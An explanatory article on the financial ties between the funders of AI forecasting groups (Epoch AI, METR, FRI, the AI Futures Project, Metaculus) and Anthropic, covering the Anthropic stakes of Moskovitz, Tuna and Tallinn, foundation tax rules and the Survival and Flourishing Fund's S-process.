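# Ties between the funders of AI forecasting and frontier AI developers

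## Who pays for AI forecasting, and what counts as a tie

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach stated levels of capability and how they will then affect jobs, growth and public safety. Governments, newspapers and AI companies all use the results. A handful of organisations, most of them nonprofits, produce the best-known forecasts and the measurements behind them, and they depend heavily on donations. Some of their largest donors made fortunes in technology and have also invested in frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the developer that comes up most often.

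A tie here is a shareholding, family relationship, board seat, job or expected donation that links a funder or forecaster to a frontier developer. Whether a tie exists is a matter of record. Whether it has changed a published forecast and whether anyone has behaved improperly are two further questions. A funder can own a large stake in Anthropic without trying to influence its grantees. Nor does a lack of ties make a forecast accurate.

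### The forecasting groups

Epoch AI collects data on AI development, including the computing power behind new models, the data centres that supply it and models' test scores. It built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for AI models, in partnership with OpenAI. The EU AI Office and the British government's technology department have both consulted Epoch AI, according to its *Funders* page, which lists its donors and clients.

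METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on a computer without help. Its most widely used figure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Other forecasters extrapolate that figure to predict when AI will manage week-long or month-long projects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on trial risk assessments.

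The AI Futures Project is a much smaller nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI. It writes detailed scenarios of the coming years, of which *AI 2027* is the best known, and it maintains a quantitative model of AI progress. Its newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, illustrates what the group recommends to US policymakers.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects and publishes other people's forecasts. According to *About FRI*, it assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk, building on the work of its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research identified "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, a reply to a critic of the field, FRI's chief executive wrote that its work had informed frontier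 developers' safety policies and that it had advised senior US national security officials, but that he could share few of the details. He also pointed to citations of FRI's work in publications including the International AI Safety Report and Stanford's AI Index, which outsiders can check more easily.

Metaculus runs a public website where people enter probabilities on thousands of questions about AI and other topics. It reports more than 1.9 million predictions. It also hosts forecasting tournaments for partner organisations. Unlike the nonprofits, it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to stated public aims.

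### From a fortune to a forecast

The money starts with a principal, the person whose wealth a funder gives away or who decides how to give it. Principals in technology often hold that wealth as shares and rarely give money to forecasters directly. The money usually passes first through a legal vehicle, and the choice of vehicle affects how much the public can see.

A private foundation is a US charity that gets its money mainly from one source. It must file a public annual return and follow rules on how much it pays out and how it deals with its own insiders. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives the money irrevocably, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends grants from the account. Outsiders usually learn whose account paid for a grant only if the donor or the recipient names the donor, as Epoch AI did with a $600,000 gift in January 2025 from Jaan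 Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A pooled fund combines money from several donors and makes grants in its own name. For example, METR thanks the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, but readers can't tell from the acknowledgement who paid into them.

The funding vehicle passes the money to the forecasting group, either for a named project or as general support that the group can spend as it likes. The group then publishes a forecast, often a year or more after the grant.

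In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public how AI would affect the US economy. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of about 2.5%, somewhat above official projections. The researchers also asked for forecasts assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, experts expected growth of about 4% a year and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. Many of the researchers work at FRI, and according to the first footnote, a grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the research. The researchers presented the project at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for the US Congress.

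Those numbers came from the respondents, not the funder. One group of respondents works for the developers in question, but the researchers report its answers separately, so readers can compare them with the economists'. The grant paid for the study, including the selection of questions and respondents.

Coefficient Giving funds FRI, is one of its customers, and uses its forecasts to help decide what else to fund. The chief executive wrote that FRI had completed commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. In an earlier FRI tournament, forecasters had expected most existing AI tests to stop distinguishing between models within a few years. He reported that this tournament had helped to prompt a Coefficient Giving call for proposals on better tests.

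### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are separate organisations, though accounts of this funding often treat them as one. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple also invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving investigates possible grants and recommends them. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and most of the grants discussed here date from before then.

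Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has never built up a staff. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz built the research team so that other donors could use it too. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organization as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures.

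Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures but not independent of Tuna and Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several bodies that award the grants: a public charity, donor-advised funds, a political arm with a different tax status, and the Good Ventures Foundation. Most of the staff work for two other entities that make no grants. Tuna chairs the boards of both, and she and Moskovitz hold two of the four seats on each.

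Other donors supplied about a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Tuna put their contribution that year at more than $200 million, and Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in all. In the press release on its change of name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from other donors in 2024. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health.

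Moskovitz and Tuna probably funded most of the AI forecasting grants up to 2025. This is less certain for later grants, because Coefficient Giving announced along with its new name that its existing programmes were becoming funds that several donors could join. Coefficient Giving is the adviser, so from 2026 on, its name in a recipient's accounts is weaker evidence that the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

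### Epoch AI's donation list

Epoch AI publishes dates and amounts for its larger gifts, so its funding is the easiest to check among these groups. Its list covers June 2022 to October 2026 and includes eighteen entries with dollar amounts.

| Donor | Entries | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 9 | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 3 | $1,246,000 | 2.5% |
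| Five other donors | 6 | $965,000 | 1.9% |
| All entries with an amount | 18 | $50,056,707 | 100% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the programme through which Tallinn does much of his giving. He too has invested in Anthropic.

A single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 makes up nearly half of the Coefficient Giving total, but Coefficient Giving's share is still about 93% without any of that month's entries. Coefficient Giving earmarked $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath. The remaining $44.4 million or so is general support, which means that Epoch AI can choose its own research but also that nearly everything it publishes depends to some degree on one funder.

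These percentages cover only the donations Epoch AI lists. It leaves out gifts below $70,000 and gives no figure for a December 2025 contribution from Schmidt Sciences towards a new set of unsolved mathematics problems. The biggest omission is probably contract work. Epoch AI names clients but not how much they paid, and it may leave out engagements under $30,000. The clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with the hedge fund Bridgewater and the investment firm Sequoia. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income must therefore be lower than its 96% share of listed donations, but outsiders can't calculate how much lower.

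### The other groups' funders

FRI appears to rely on the same source. A copy of its home page, Forecasting Research Institute's *Advancing the science of forecasting for the public good*, credits "Coefficient Giving and other philanthropic foundations" without naming the others. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* reports two early grants totaling $6,305,675 over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes another $1,071,000 over two years for a standing panel of experts on AI progress. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists the largest grant, $10,080,000 in general support. Together these grants total about $17.5 million. Unlike Epoch AI, FRI does not list the percentage of its funding that comes from each funder, so the grants' share of its budget cannot be calculated.

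The evidence for Metaculus is older. In its review of 2022, Metaculus reported a core grant of $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that summer. The grant shows that Metaculus depended substantially on Open Philanthropy then, but it is poor evidence of who pays for the site four years later.

The AI Futures Project has different funders, mainly the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it does not name.

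METR has the broadest base of funders and the strictest rules on whose money it accepts. It says its first large funding came from the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. It also thanks many foundations and individuals, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations. It doesn't name Coefficient Giving, though it says it has many other supporters. METR reports that it has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does accept free access to the companies' models, in amounts it calls significant.

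The Moskovitz and Tuna shareholding is therefore most relevant to Epoch AI and FRI, while Tallinn's investments are more relevant to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic investors fund several AI forecasting groups, but to very different degrees.

### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could improperly influence a judgement, whether or not it does. A forecaster's primary interest is getting the forecast right. Secondary interests might be a share price, a friend's career or the renewal of a grant. Even a scrupulous forecaster can have a conflict, so finding one is not evidence of bad faith.

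Financial conflicts arise when someone stands to gain or lose money. The clearest example is owning shares in a frontier developer. Personal conflicts come from relationships, such as marriage to a developer's executive or a long friendship with its staff. The two kinds often overlap because spouses commonly share their wealth.

An institutional conflict belongs to the organisation, and it can exist even if no employee owns shares or knows anyone at a developer. Epoch AI invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, and it sells services to companies whose models it tests. METR needs developers to keep giving it access to their systems. As safeguards, Epoch AI asks for full editorial independence over anything publishable and undertakes to disclose industry sponsorship, while METR promises to reduce conflicts in its company assessments where it can and to disclose the rest.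 An organisation cannot recuse itself as an individual can, because it cannot separate itself from its own finances.

Moskovitz and Tuna's shares create a conflict of interest for the people who decide which forecasters to fund. Epoch AI's researchers don't gain directly from those shares, but they depend on a funder they might not want to disappoint. They would depend on it just as much if Moskovitz and Tuna had never invested in AI.

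A funder's beliefs can influence the same decisions even when no money is at stake. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she had not at first fully shared her colleagues' urgency about AI, but that years of watching the technology advance had changed her mind. A funder who sees AI as urgent may well prefer forecasters who do too. If the forecasts that Coefficient Giving pays for turned out to lean one way, its principals' beliefs would be as plausible an explanation as their shareholdings.

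## The Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Dustin Moskovitz first bought Anthropic shares in 2021, when the company raised $124 million in its Series A, a start-up's first major sale of shares to outside investors. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Anthropic also named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as participants, but did not disclose how much each invested. Moskovitz was not among the investors Anthropic named in its next round, in 2022, so the company's announcements show one purchase, though he could have made others without publicity.

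Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025. Most of the details come from Forbes reporting that other outlets have relayed. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes reported that the couple had moved the stake into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the stake at $500 million and wrote that the purpose was "to reinvest its returns". A spokesperson later told The New York Times that the couple had wanted to avoid profiting personally, according to an Associated Press article on WFTV's website.

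Protos quotes Moskovitz as saying, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." He probably meant Good Ventures, but his statement doesn't include the owner's legal name, and some of the rules below depend on which legal entity owns the shares.

The foundation could not easily have sold the shares before 2026. Anthropic treats any transfer of its stock without board approval as void, according to a notice to buyers described in Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). In February 2026 the company let shareholders sell up to $6 billion of stock, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* reports that the offer was for current and former employees.

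Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. There is no public report that the couple's foundation has sold any, but a sale could easily go unnoticed. US securities law requires a listed company's directors, senior officers and largest shareholders to report their trades promptly, and a holder of less than 1% is normally none of these. Institutions that manage more than $100 million of listed shares must also report their holdings every quarter. If the foundation or its investment manager files such a report for the end of 2026, the report may show the stake for the first time.

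### Two estimates of its size

The couple do not appear to have published how many shares they gave. Outsiders rely on two figures from Forbes, both of which Protos repeats: an estimate of $500 million in November 2025, and a later statement that the donated shares were at most 0.8% of the company.

Converting a dollar figure for the shares into a percentage of Anthropic requires the company's total value, which was changing fast. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in September 2025 and at around $350 billion by early December, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. At the listing in November, it sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest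 IPO ever*.

The table applies each estimate to three of those valuations. It keeps the percentage fixed, which overstates the later values somewhat.

| Estimate | Share of Anthropic | At $183bn | At $965bn | At $1.5tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million, measured at the September 2025 valuation | 0.27% | $0.5bn | $2.6bn | $4.1bn |
| Forbes's later upper limit | 0.8% | $1.5bn | $7.7bn | $12.0bn |

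The two estimates differ by a factor of three. One possible reason is that the second is only an upper bound. Another is that the $500 million may be the stake's value when the couple gave it away, several months before Forbes published the figure. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in early 2025, and $500 million is 0.83% of that, which would make the two estimates almost identical. Coacci's description of the couple "moving a $500 million stake" fits that reading, but Protos presents the figure as the stake's estimated value in November. None of the outlets explains how Forbes reached either number.

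The early 2025 reading is probably better, because it explains both figures without assuming Forbes tripled its estimate. If it is right, the stake is much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top row.

### Dilution

A shareholder's percentage is diluted, meaning it falls, whenever a company issues new shares to someone else. If a foundation owns s of a company's N shares and the company issues M more to new investors, the foundation's portion drops from s/N to s/(N + M). Investors usually know the money raised and the valuation, so it is quicker to divide the money raised by the valuation including the new money. The result is the fraction of the company that the new investors receive, and every existing holder's percentage shrinks by that fraction.

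In May 2026 the new investors received about 6.7% of Anthropic ($65 billion of $965 billion), assuming that the valuation includes the money they put in. A holder with 0.8% before the round would have had about 0.75% after it. The value of that stake would have stayed at about $7.2 billion, since the company was worth $900 billion before the new money and $965 billion after it. Dilution costs a holder money only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth.

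The listing diluted existing holders by a similar amount. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale at the same price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic raises $81 billion in record IPO*. The founders sold about $2 billion of the shares on offer, so roughly $105 billion of the shares were new, or 7% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. A stake of 0.8% before the May round would therefore have shrunk to about 0.69% by the end of the listing, worth $10.4 billion instead of $12 billion.

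The same correction reduces the lower estimate from $4.1 billion to about $3.6 billion. Anthropic also issued shares between September 2025 and May 2026, including to Microsoft and Nvidia, which would reduce the estimate further. A reasonable range for the stake at the listing price is about $3 billion to $12 billion, if the foundation kept all its shares and bought no more.

Percentage estimates also depend on which shares are counted. Financial Express notes that the $1.5 trillion valuation is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes stock options and restricted stock, which employees may receive or convert into ordinary shares later. A holder has a smaller percentage of this larger total than of the shares already issued, so multiplying a percentage of the issued shares by the fully diluted valuation overstates the value of the holding.

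### How accurate such estimates are

Journalists estimated the stakes of Anthropic's seven founders before the listing, and regulatory filings then gave better numbers, so the estimates can be checked. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion per founder at the $183 billion valuation, which works out at 2.0% of the company each. Transformer reported Forbes's figure as roughly 1.8% in March, and by late May it was just over 1.7%, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic’s seven cofounders each see net worth more than double to $16.6B* (2026). Dilution would produce such a gradual decline. In the same week, however, NDTV relayed a Bloomberg estimate of less than 1% each, worth about $8 billion, which was about half Forbes's figure.

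Bourgi's *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO* reports from the filings that each founder offered $280.4 million of shares in the listing, about 1.4% of their holding. Each founder's holding was therefore worth about $20 billion at $83 a share and made up 1.3% of the company. Adjusted for the 7% dilution in the listing, Forbes's May estimate was about a fifth too high and Bloomberg's was about two fifths too low. Some of the difference may come from gifts of shares or from the choice between issued and fully diluted totals.

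Forbes had less information about the stake of Moskovitz and Tuna, who are neither founders nor executives of Anthropic. An error of similar size would make any exact figure for the stake, including the $12 billion in the table, unreliable, but the stake would still be worth billions of dollars.

### What the gift changed

Before the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna grew richer when Anthropic's share price rose. They could have sold the shares and spent the proceeds, borrowed against them or left them to their heirs. They gave up these options when they donated the shares, because a gift to a charity is irrevocable. At the time, the stake was small compared with the rest of their wealth. Coacci put Moskovitz's remaining fortune at about $10 billion in November 2025. By the higher estimate, the shares he gave away were worth more than that a year later.

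The timing probably also cost the couple a large tax deduction. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that someone who gives listed shares to charity can deduct their full market value and avoids tax on the gain. A donor who gives unlisted shares to a private foundation can generally deduct only what the shares originally cost. Moskovitz and Tuna gave their shares while Anthropic was still private. If Good Ventures received them, the couple avoided tax on the gain but could deduct no more than a small part of the shares' value. Waiting for the listing would have allowed a far bigger deduction, subject to annual limits based on their income.

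Moskovitz's claim of "no personal benefit" is plausible in the financial sense if, as he says, the foundation holds all the shares. But the claim covers only Anthropic, and his fortune began with shares in Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops frontier models.

The gift makes less difference to how the money will eventually be used. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Tuna left her job as a journalist in 2010 and set out to give away most of the couple's wealth. By the time of her conversation at Stanford PACS, they had given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. They would probably have donated much of the proceeds even if they had kept the shares in their own names. In either case, a higher share price means more money for the causes they support, which include AI safety and forecasting.

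Moskovitz and Tuna have a weaker conflict of interest than when they owned the shares, because they can no longer enrich themselves. They still have some conflict because they decide how to use the foundation's money. A bigger budget gives them more influence over the fields they fund, and they could want that as much as personal wealth. Much of the conflict is now institutional and belongs to the foundation.

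### The private foundation rules

US tax law places special restrictions on private foundations, mainly in sections 4941 to 4944 of the Internal Revenue Code. Congress designed these rules to stop wealthy families from using tax-exempt foundations for private advantage or storing money in them indefinitely. The rules apply to the Anthropic stake if a private foundation such as Good Ventures owns it. The phrase "nonprofit vehicle" could also describe a donor-advised fund or a politically active nonprofit, and some of the rules would not apply if the couple used one of those.

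A private foundation that makes grants must distribute about 5% of the value of its investment assets each year, and it has until the end of the following year to do so. Grants and reasonable administrative costs count towards the total. A foundation that distributes too little owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a much higher tax if it still doesn't distribute the money.

A foundation values unlisted shares once a year, usually by appraisal, but it values listed shares every month and uses the average. Now that Anthropic is listed, the stake's contribution to the minimum payout will follow the market price. At the listing price, that contribution would be about $150 million a year for a $3 billion stake and $600 million for a $12 billion one. The foundation can make these grants from its other assets without selling any Anthropic shares.

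The law against self-dealing bars most transactions between a foundation and its "disqualified persons", who include its large donors and managers and their spouses, children and parents. A foundation may not sell property to these people or lend them money, even on fair terms, so Moskovitz could not buy the Anthropic shares back even at the market price. A foundation also may not use its income or assets for these people's benefit.

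The ban also covers companies in which insiders together hold more than 35% of the votes. Their share of Anthropic's votes is far below that, so the couple's stake doesn't make the company a disqualified person.

A grant to a forecasting group doesn't normally count as self-dealing either. Suppose Good Ventures paid for a forecast that made investors more optimistic about AI, and the price of Anthropic's shares rose. The foundation would gain because it owns the shares, and the law allows that. If Moskovitz or Tuna also owned shares personally, they would gain too, and a lawyer would have to ask whether that benefit was more than incidental. The word "entirely" in Moskovitz's statement is therefore important.

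Under the business holdings rule, a foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The rule is meant to prevent families from controlling businesses through charities. A foundation that owns no more than 2% of a company's votes and 2% of its total value does not have to count what its insiders own. Forbes's upper limit of 0.8% is well within this exemption, so the rule does not require the foundation to sell.

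The rule limits how much of the company the foundation can own, but not how much of its wealth the foundation can keep in one company, which matters more here. Section 4944 penalises investments so risky that they endanger a foundation's charitable work, but it generally exempts assets the foundation received as gifts. State laws require charities to diversify their investments, though nearly all allow exceptions for special circumstances. The foundation's managers therefore have considerable freedom to hold or sell the shares.

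A foundation can own billions of dollars of stock in an AI company and pay for forecasts about AI without breaking any of these rules. The law allows this institutional conflict because it relies on the ban on private gain and has no equivalent of recusal for a foundation whose investments overlap with the subjects of its grants.

### The foundation's budget

The Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax return reports assets of $10.1 billion, according to Protos. A stake of $500 million would be 5% of that. The return does not name Anthropic, since it lists private investments only under general headings, and it cannot include the shares if it covers a year before 2025. Adding the stake at its listing-price value of $3 billion to $12 billion would bring the total to about $13 billion to $22 billion. Anthropic would make up between a quarter and a little over half of that total.

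This assumes that the foundation's other assets have kept their value and that it has not sold any Anthropic shares. A collapse of Anthropic in early 2025 would have cost the foundation a few per cent of its assets. By the time of the listing, a collapse could have cost it as much as half, even without a new investment in the company.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, CNA reported, and Bourgi found them just below the original $83 a week later. A stake of 0.8% would have been worth about $16 billion at the opening price, $14 billion at the close and slightly less than $12 billion after a week. The drop over that week is about twice what Coefficient Giving expected to give away in 2026.

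A foundation can afford to spend more over several years when its assets rise, although it does not adjust its grants to daily prices. It may increase its spending before it has sold anything. In early September 2026, more than two months before Anthropic's listing, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much that year as in the previous one and was on track to reach $2 billion (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

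The Anthropic stake may have contributed to this growth, but there is little evidence that it did. The Next Web reports that roughly half of the $2 billion was a $1 billion allocation to global health charities, which Coefficient Giving called a one-off surge. According to WFTV, Coefficient Giving said when it announced the allocation that it expected considerably more funding for such work in future. That money could come from both the couple's shares and other donors, including Anthropic's employees. The couple were already giving more than the law required, which was about $500 million (five per cent of $10.1 billion). Coacci reported that they had donated more than $600 million in 2025 by early November.

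In response to the suggestion that Coefficient Giving itself benefited from the transfer, Berger wrote that the shares did not literally go to the organization, according to Protos. This is consistent with what Moskovitz said. Coefficient Giving does not own the stake, and its staff cannot sell it.

If the Good Ventures Foundation owns the shares, their value affects how much money Coefficient Giving's staff can recommend for grants, including for AI forecasting, even if the staff own no shares themselves. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

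## Jaan Tallinn, FTX and the policy of investing in the developers one warns about

In 2021, Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million funding round in which Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares. A lead investor usually puts in the most money, so Tallinn's original stake was probably larger than Moskovitz's. Tallinn also invested in the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Neither he nor Anthropic appears to have published the size of his holding.

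By then Tallinn had spent years warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He had co-founded two organisations that study such dangers, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) traces his concern to his experience as an early investor in DeepMind, a London AI company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so he was no longer a shareholder when he began to fund the forecasting groups. He was also an early backer of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and had no shares to sell.

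Tallinn was Anthropic's lead investor, but accounts differ on whether he sat on its board as a director or attended its meetings as an observer. A director votes on the company's decisions and owes it a duty of loyalty, while an observer usually hears the same discussions but has no vote and no such duty. In either role, he would have learned things about Anthropic's plans that outside forecasters did not know and that he could not freely tell them.

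### Why he invests

Tallinn has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on making it safer. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found venture capital without him. He also says that he can give more when he is richer, and that his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly, which makes the shares a kind of hedge.

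People often ask Tallinn why someone who fears AI would invest in it, and he accepts that the criticism is fair from one point of view. One investor's refusal changes little if someone else buys the shares, but Anthropic might have had a harder start if every investor who feared AI had refused. Under functional decision theory, people should decide as though they were also deciding for everyone who reasons as they do, so Tallinn should count the combined effect of all those refusals. He has said he uses the theory's name loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts.

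He made this concession after hearing from someone who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. That person doesn't rely on functional decision theory and doubts that people's decisions are similar enough for it to apply. The person refused mainly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought was dangerous. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favour in what he thought and said. Anyone who owns shares in a developer and pays for forecasts of its progress runs the same risk of bias.

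Another critic told Tallinn that an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticise the company later. The critic suggested that he publish his concerns about a start-up before buying its shares. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real drawback. It had made him hesitate, and around the time of the investment he discussed the question with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are among the researchers most pessimistic about AI. But he does not think that declining would clearly have led to a better outcome.

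The critic also argued that Anthropic would have found it harder to get started without money and goodwill from people worried about AI. Tallinn replied that the founders could have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, but didn't want investors' desire for profit to play a big part in their strategy. He thought it plausible that sympathetic investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, but he wasn't sure.

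Tallinn's claim about the money is hard to test. Anthropic raised much more in 2022, but about 86% of that round came from FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose founder was also a large donor to AI safety. The round is therefore weak evidence of whether ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic's first two years. Tallinn's claim is much stronger from 2023, when large technology companies began to invest.

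Tallinn says the second half of the policy has been difficult to carry out. When asked whether he had yet taken any profit from Anthropic, he answered that his giving was badly constrained by assets he could not easily sell, and that the policy would not work well if powerful AI arrived very soon. Kahn reported in 2020 that Tallinn kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, so the grants he made up to 2025 probably depended more on the price of cryptocurrency than on Anthropic. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should make it easier for him to sell his shares and donate the money.

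He has sometimes both invested in a company and donated to it. Between 2018 and 2020 he gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty, a London AI company, for research on making AI systems safer and easier to understand. His investment company owned just under 9% of Faculty at the time, according to Kahn. A gift like this can increase the value of the donor's shares, but a stake of that size limited his gain to about nine cents per dollar donated.

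### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main channel for grants, recommended about $2 million in its first round, in late 2019, and $34.3 million in 2025. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. In its "S-process", short for "simulation process", evaluators called recommenders study the applications, and software combines their opinions into grants.

1. Tallinn selects the recommenders. In 2021 he drew up a list of suitable people and chose among them partly at random. There were twelve in 2024 and again in 2025.
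2. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, depending on how much the applicant has already received. Economists call this a marginal value function.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates.
4. Tallinn writes a similar function for each recommender, which expresses how much he values letting that person direct the next dollar.
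5. The software distributes the budget in steps of $1,000. At each step it assigns the money to the recommender whom Tallinn values most at that point, and then to the applicant whom that recommender values most.
6. Tallinn can adjust the results before he pays.

In 2021 the recommenders described each function with three numbers: the value of the first dollar (a), the amount beyond which more money would be useless (b), and the curvature of the line between them. If the line is straight, the next dollar after an applicant has received x dollars is worth a(1 − x/b).

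Suppose a recommender values the first dollar for group X at 10 and thinks X could use up to $500,000. She values the first dollar for group Y at 6 and thinks Y could use up to $300,000. Her first $200,000 all goes to X, because each dollar does more good there. By then the value of another dollar for X has fallen to 6, the same as the first dollar for Y, so the software divides any further money equally between them. If she directs $300,000 in total, X receives $250,000 and Y receives $50,000.

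Another recommender who thinks X is worthless can't cancel that grant. He can only direct his own share of the money elsewhere, unless he persuades her to change her estimates. An applicant with one enthusiastic supporter therefore does better than one whom everyone mildly likes. The fund intends this and warns that its list of grants doesn't represent the group's average opinion. To give the average some weight, it adds a simulated recommender whose functions are the mean of everyone else's, and which accounted for about a tenth of the 2025 recommendations.

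### How much Tallinn decides

The S-process partly separates Tallinn from the choice of grantees. In an ordinary round, he doesn't have to form an opinion about METR or the AI Futures Project, and a recommender can support a group he would not have picked. The recommenders also don't profit from his Anthropic shares.

He nevertheless has influence at every stage. He is the only funder of the 2026 rounds, and he gives applicants and evaluators written guidance on his priorities. Before a round begins, most applicants must win a small "speculation grant" to be sure of consideration. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn or one of its advisers chooses the people who approve these grants. Tallinn then decides how far to trust each recommender. In one 2021 round, the largest sum directed by a recommender was about twice the smallest.

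Tallinn can also ignore the S-process's recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms that funders may make grants the process did not endorse and talk to recommenders outside it as much as they like. The S-process is therefore closer to a panel of advisers than to a blind trust, in which an owner gives up control.

The recommenders have their own conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round, they declared these conflicts and the group voted on each one. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the rest of the discussion or direct money to the applicant. The 2025 results look consistent with such a rule. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were recommenders in the main group that year. That group supplied only $46,000 of the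 $1.6 million recommended for their institute. The rest came from a separate group of three, who focused on the effects of AI on freedom.

Recusal is a weaker safeguard when the public doesn't know who the evaluators are. Six of the twelve recommenders were anonymous in 2024, and three of the twelve in 2025. The fund knows their names, but outsiders can't check whether they work for a grantee or own shares in a developer. The 2021 procedure covered recommenders but not the funder, whose investments affect every AI grant.

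### Grants to forecasting groups

The fund recommended money for the AI Futures Project and METR in both 2024 and 2025, and for Metaculus in 2025. The totals can be misleading because some of the 2025 money was a matching pledge, which the recipient receives only if it raises money from other donors. The table divides each total into the speculation grant, the matching pledge and the rest of the grant.

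| Recipient | Year | Speculation grant | Rest of grant | Matching pledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | $190,000 | $315,000 | none | $505,000 |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | $95,000 | $1,440,000 | $500,000 | $2,035,000 |
| METR | 2024 | $20,000 | $184,000 | none | $204,000 |
| METR | 2025 | $120,000 | $0 | $428,000 | $548,000 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | $65,000 | $685,000 | none | $750,000 |

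The 2024 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Neither year's list includes Epoch AI or the Forecasting Research Institute, although Epoch AI has received money from Tallinn and the fund at other times.

These are recommendations, and the fund notes that Tallinn may not complete all of them. He did pay the largest one. In September 2025 the AI Futures Project (2025) reported receiving $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from unnamed private donors. Tallinn's money made up about a third of the new funding it announced. The matching pledge offered a dollar for each further dollar the project raised by the end of June 2026, up to $500,000.

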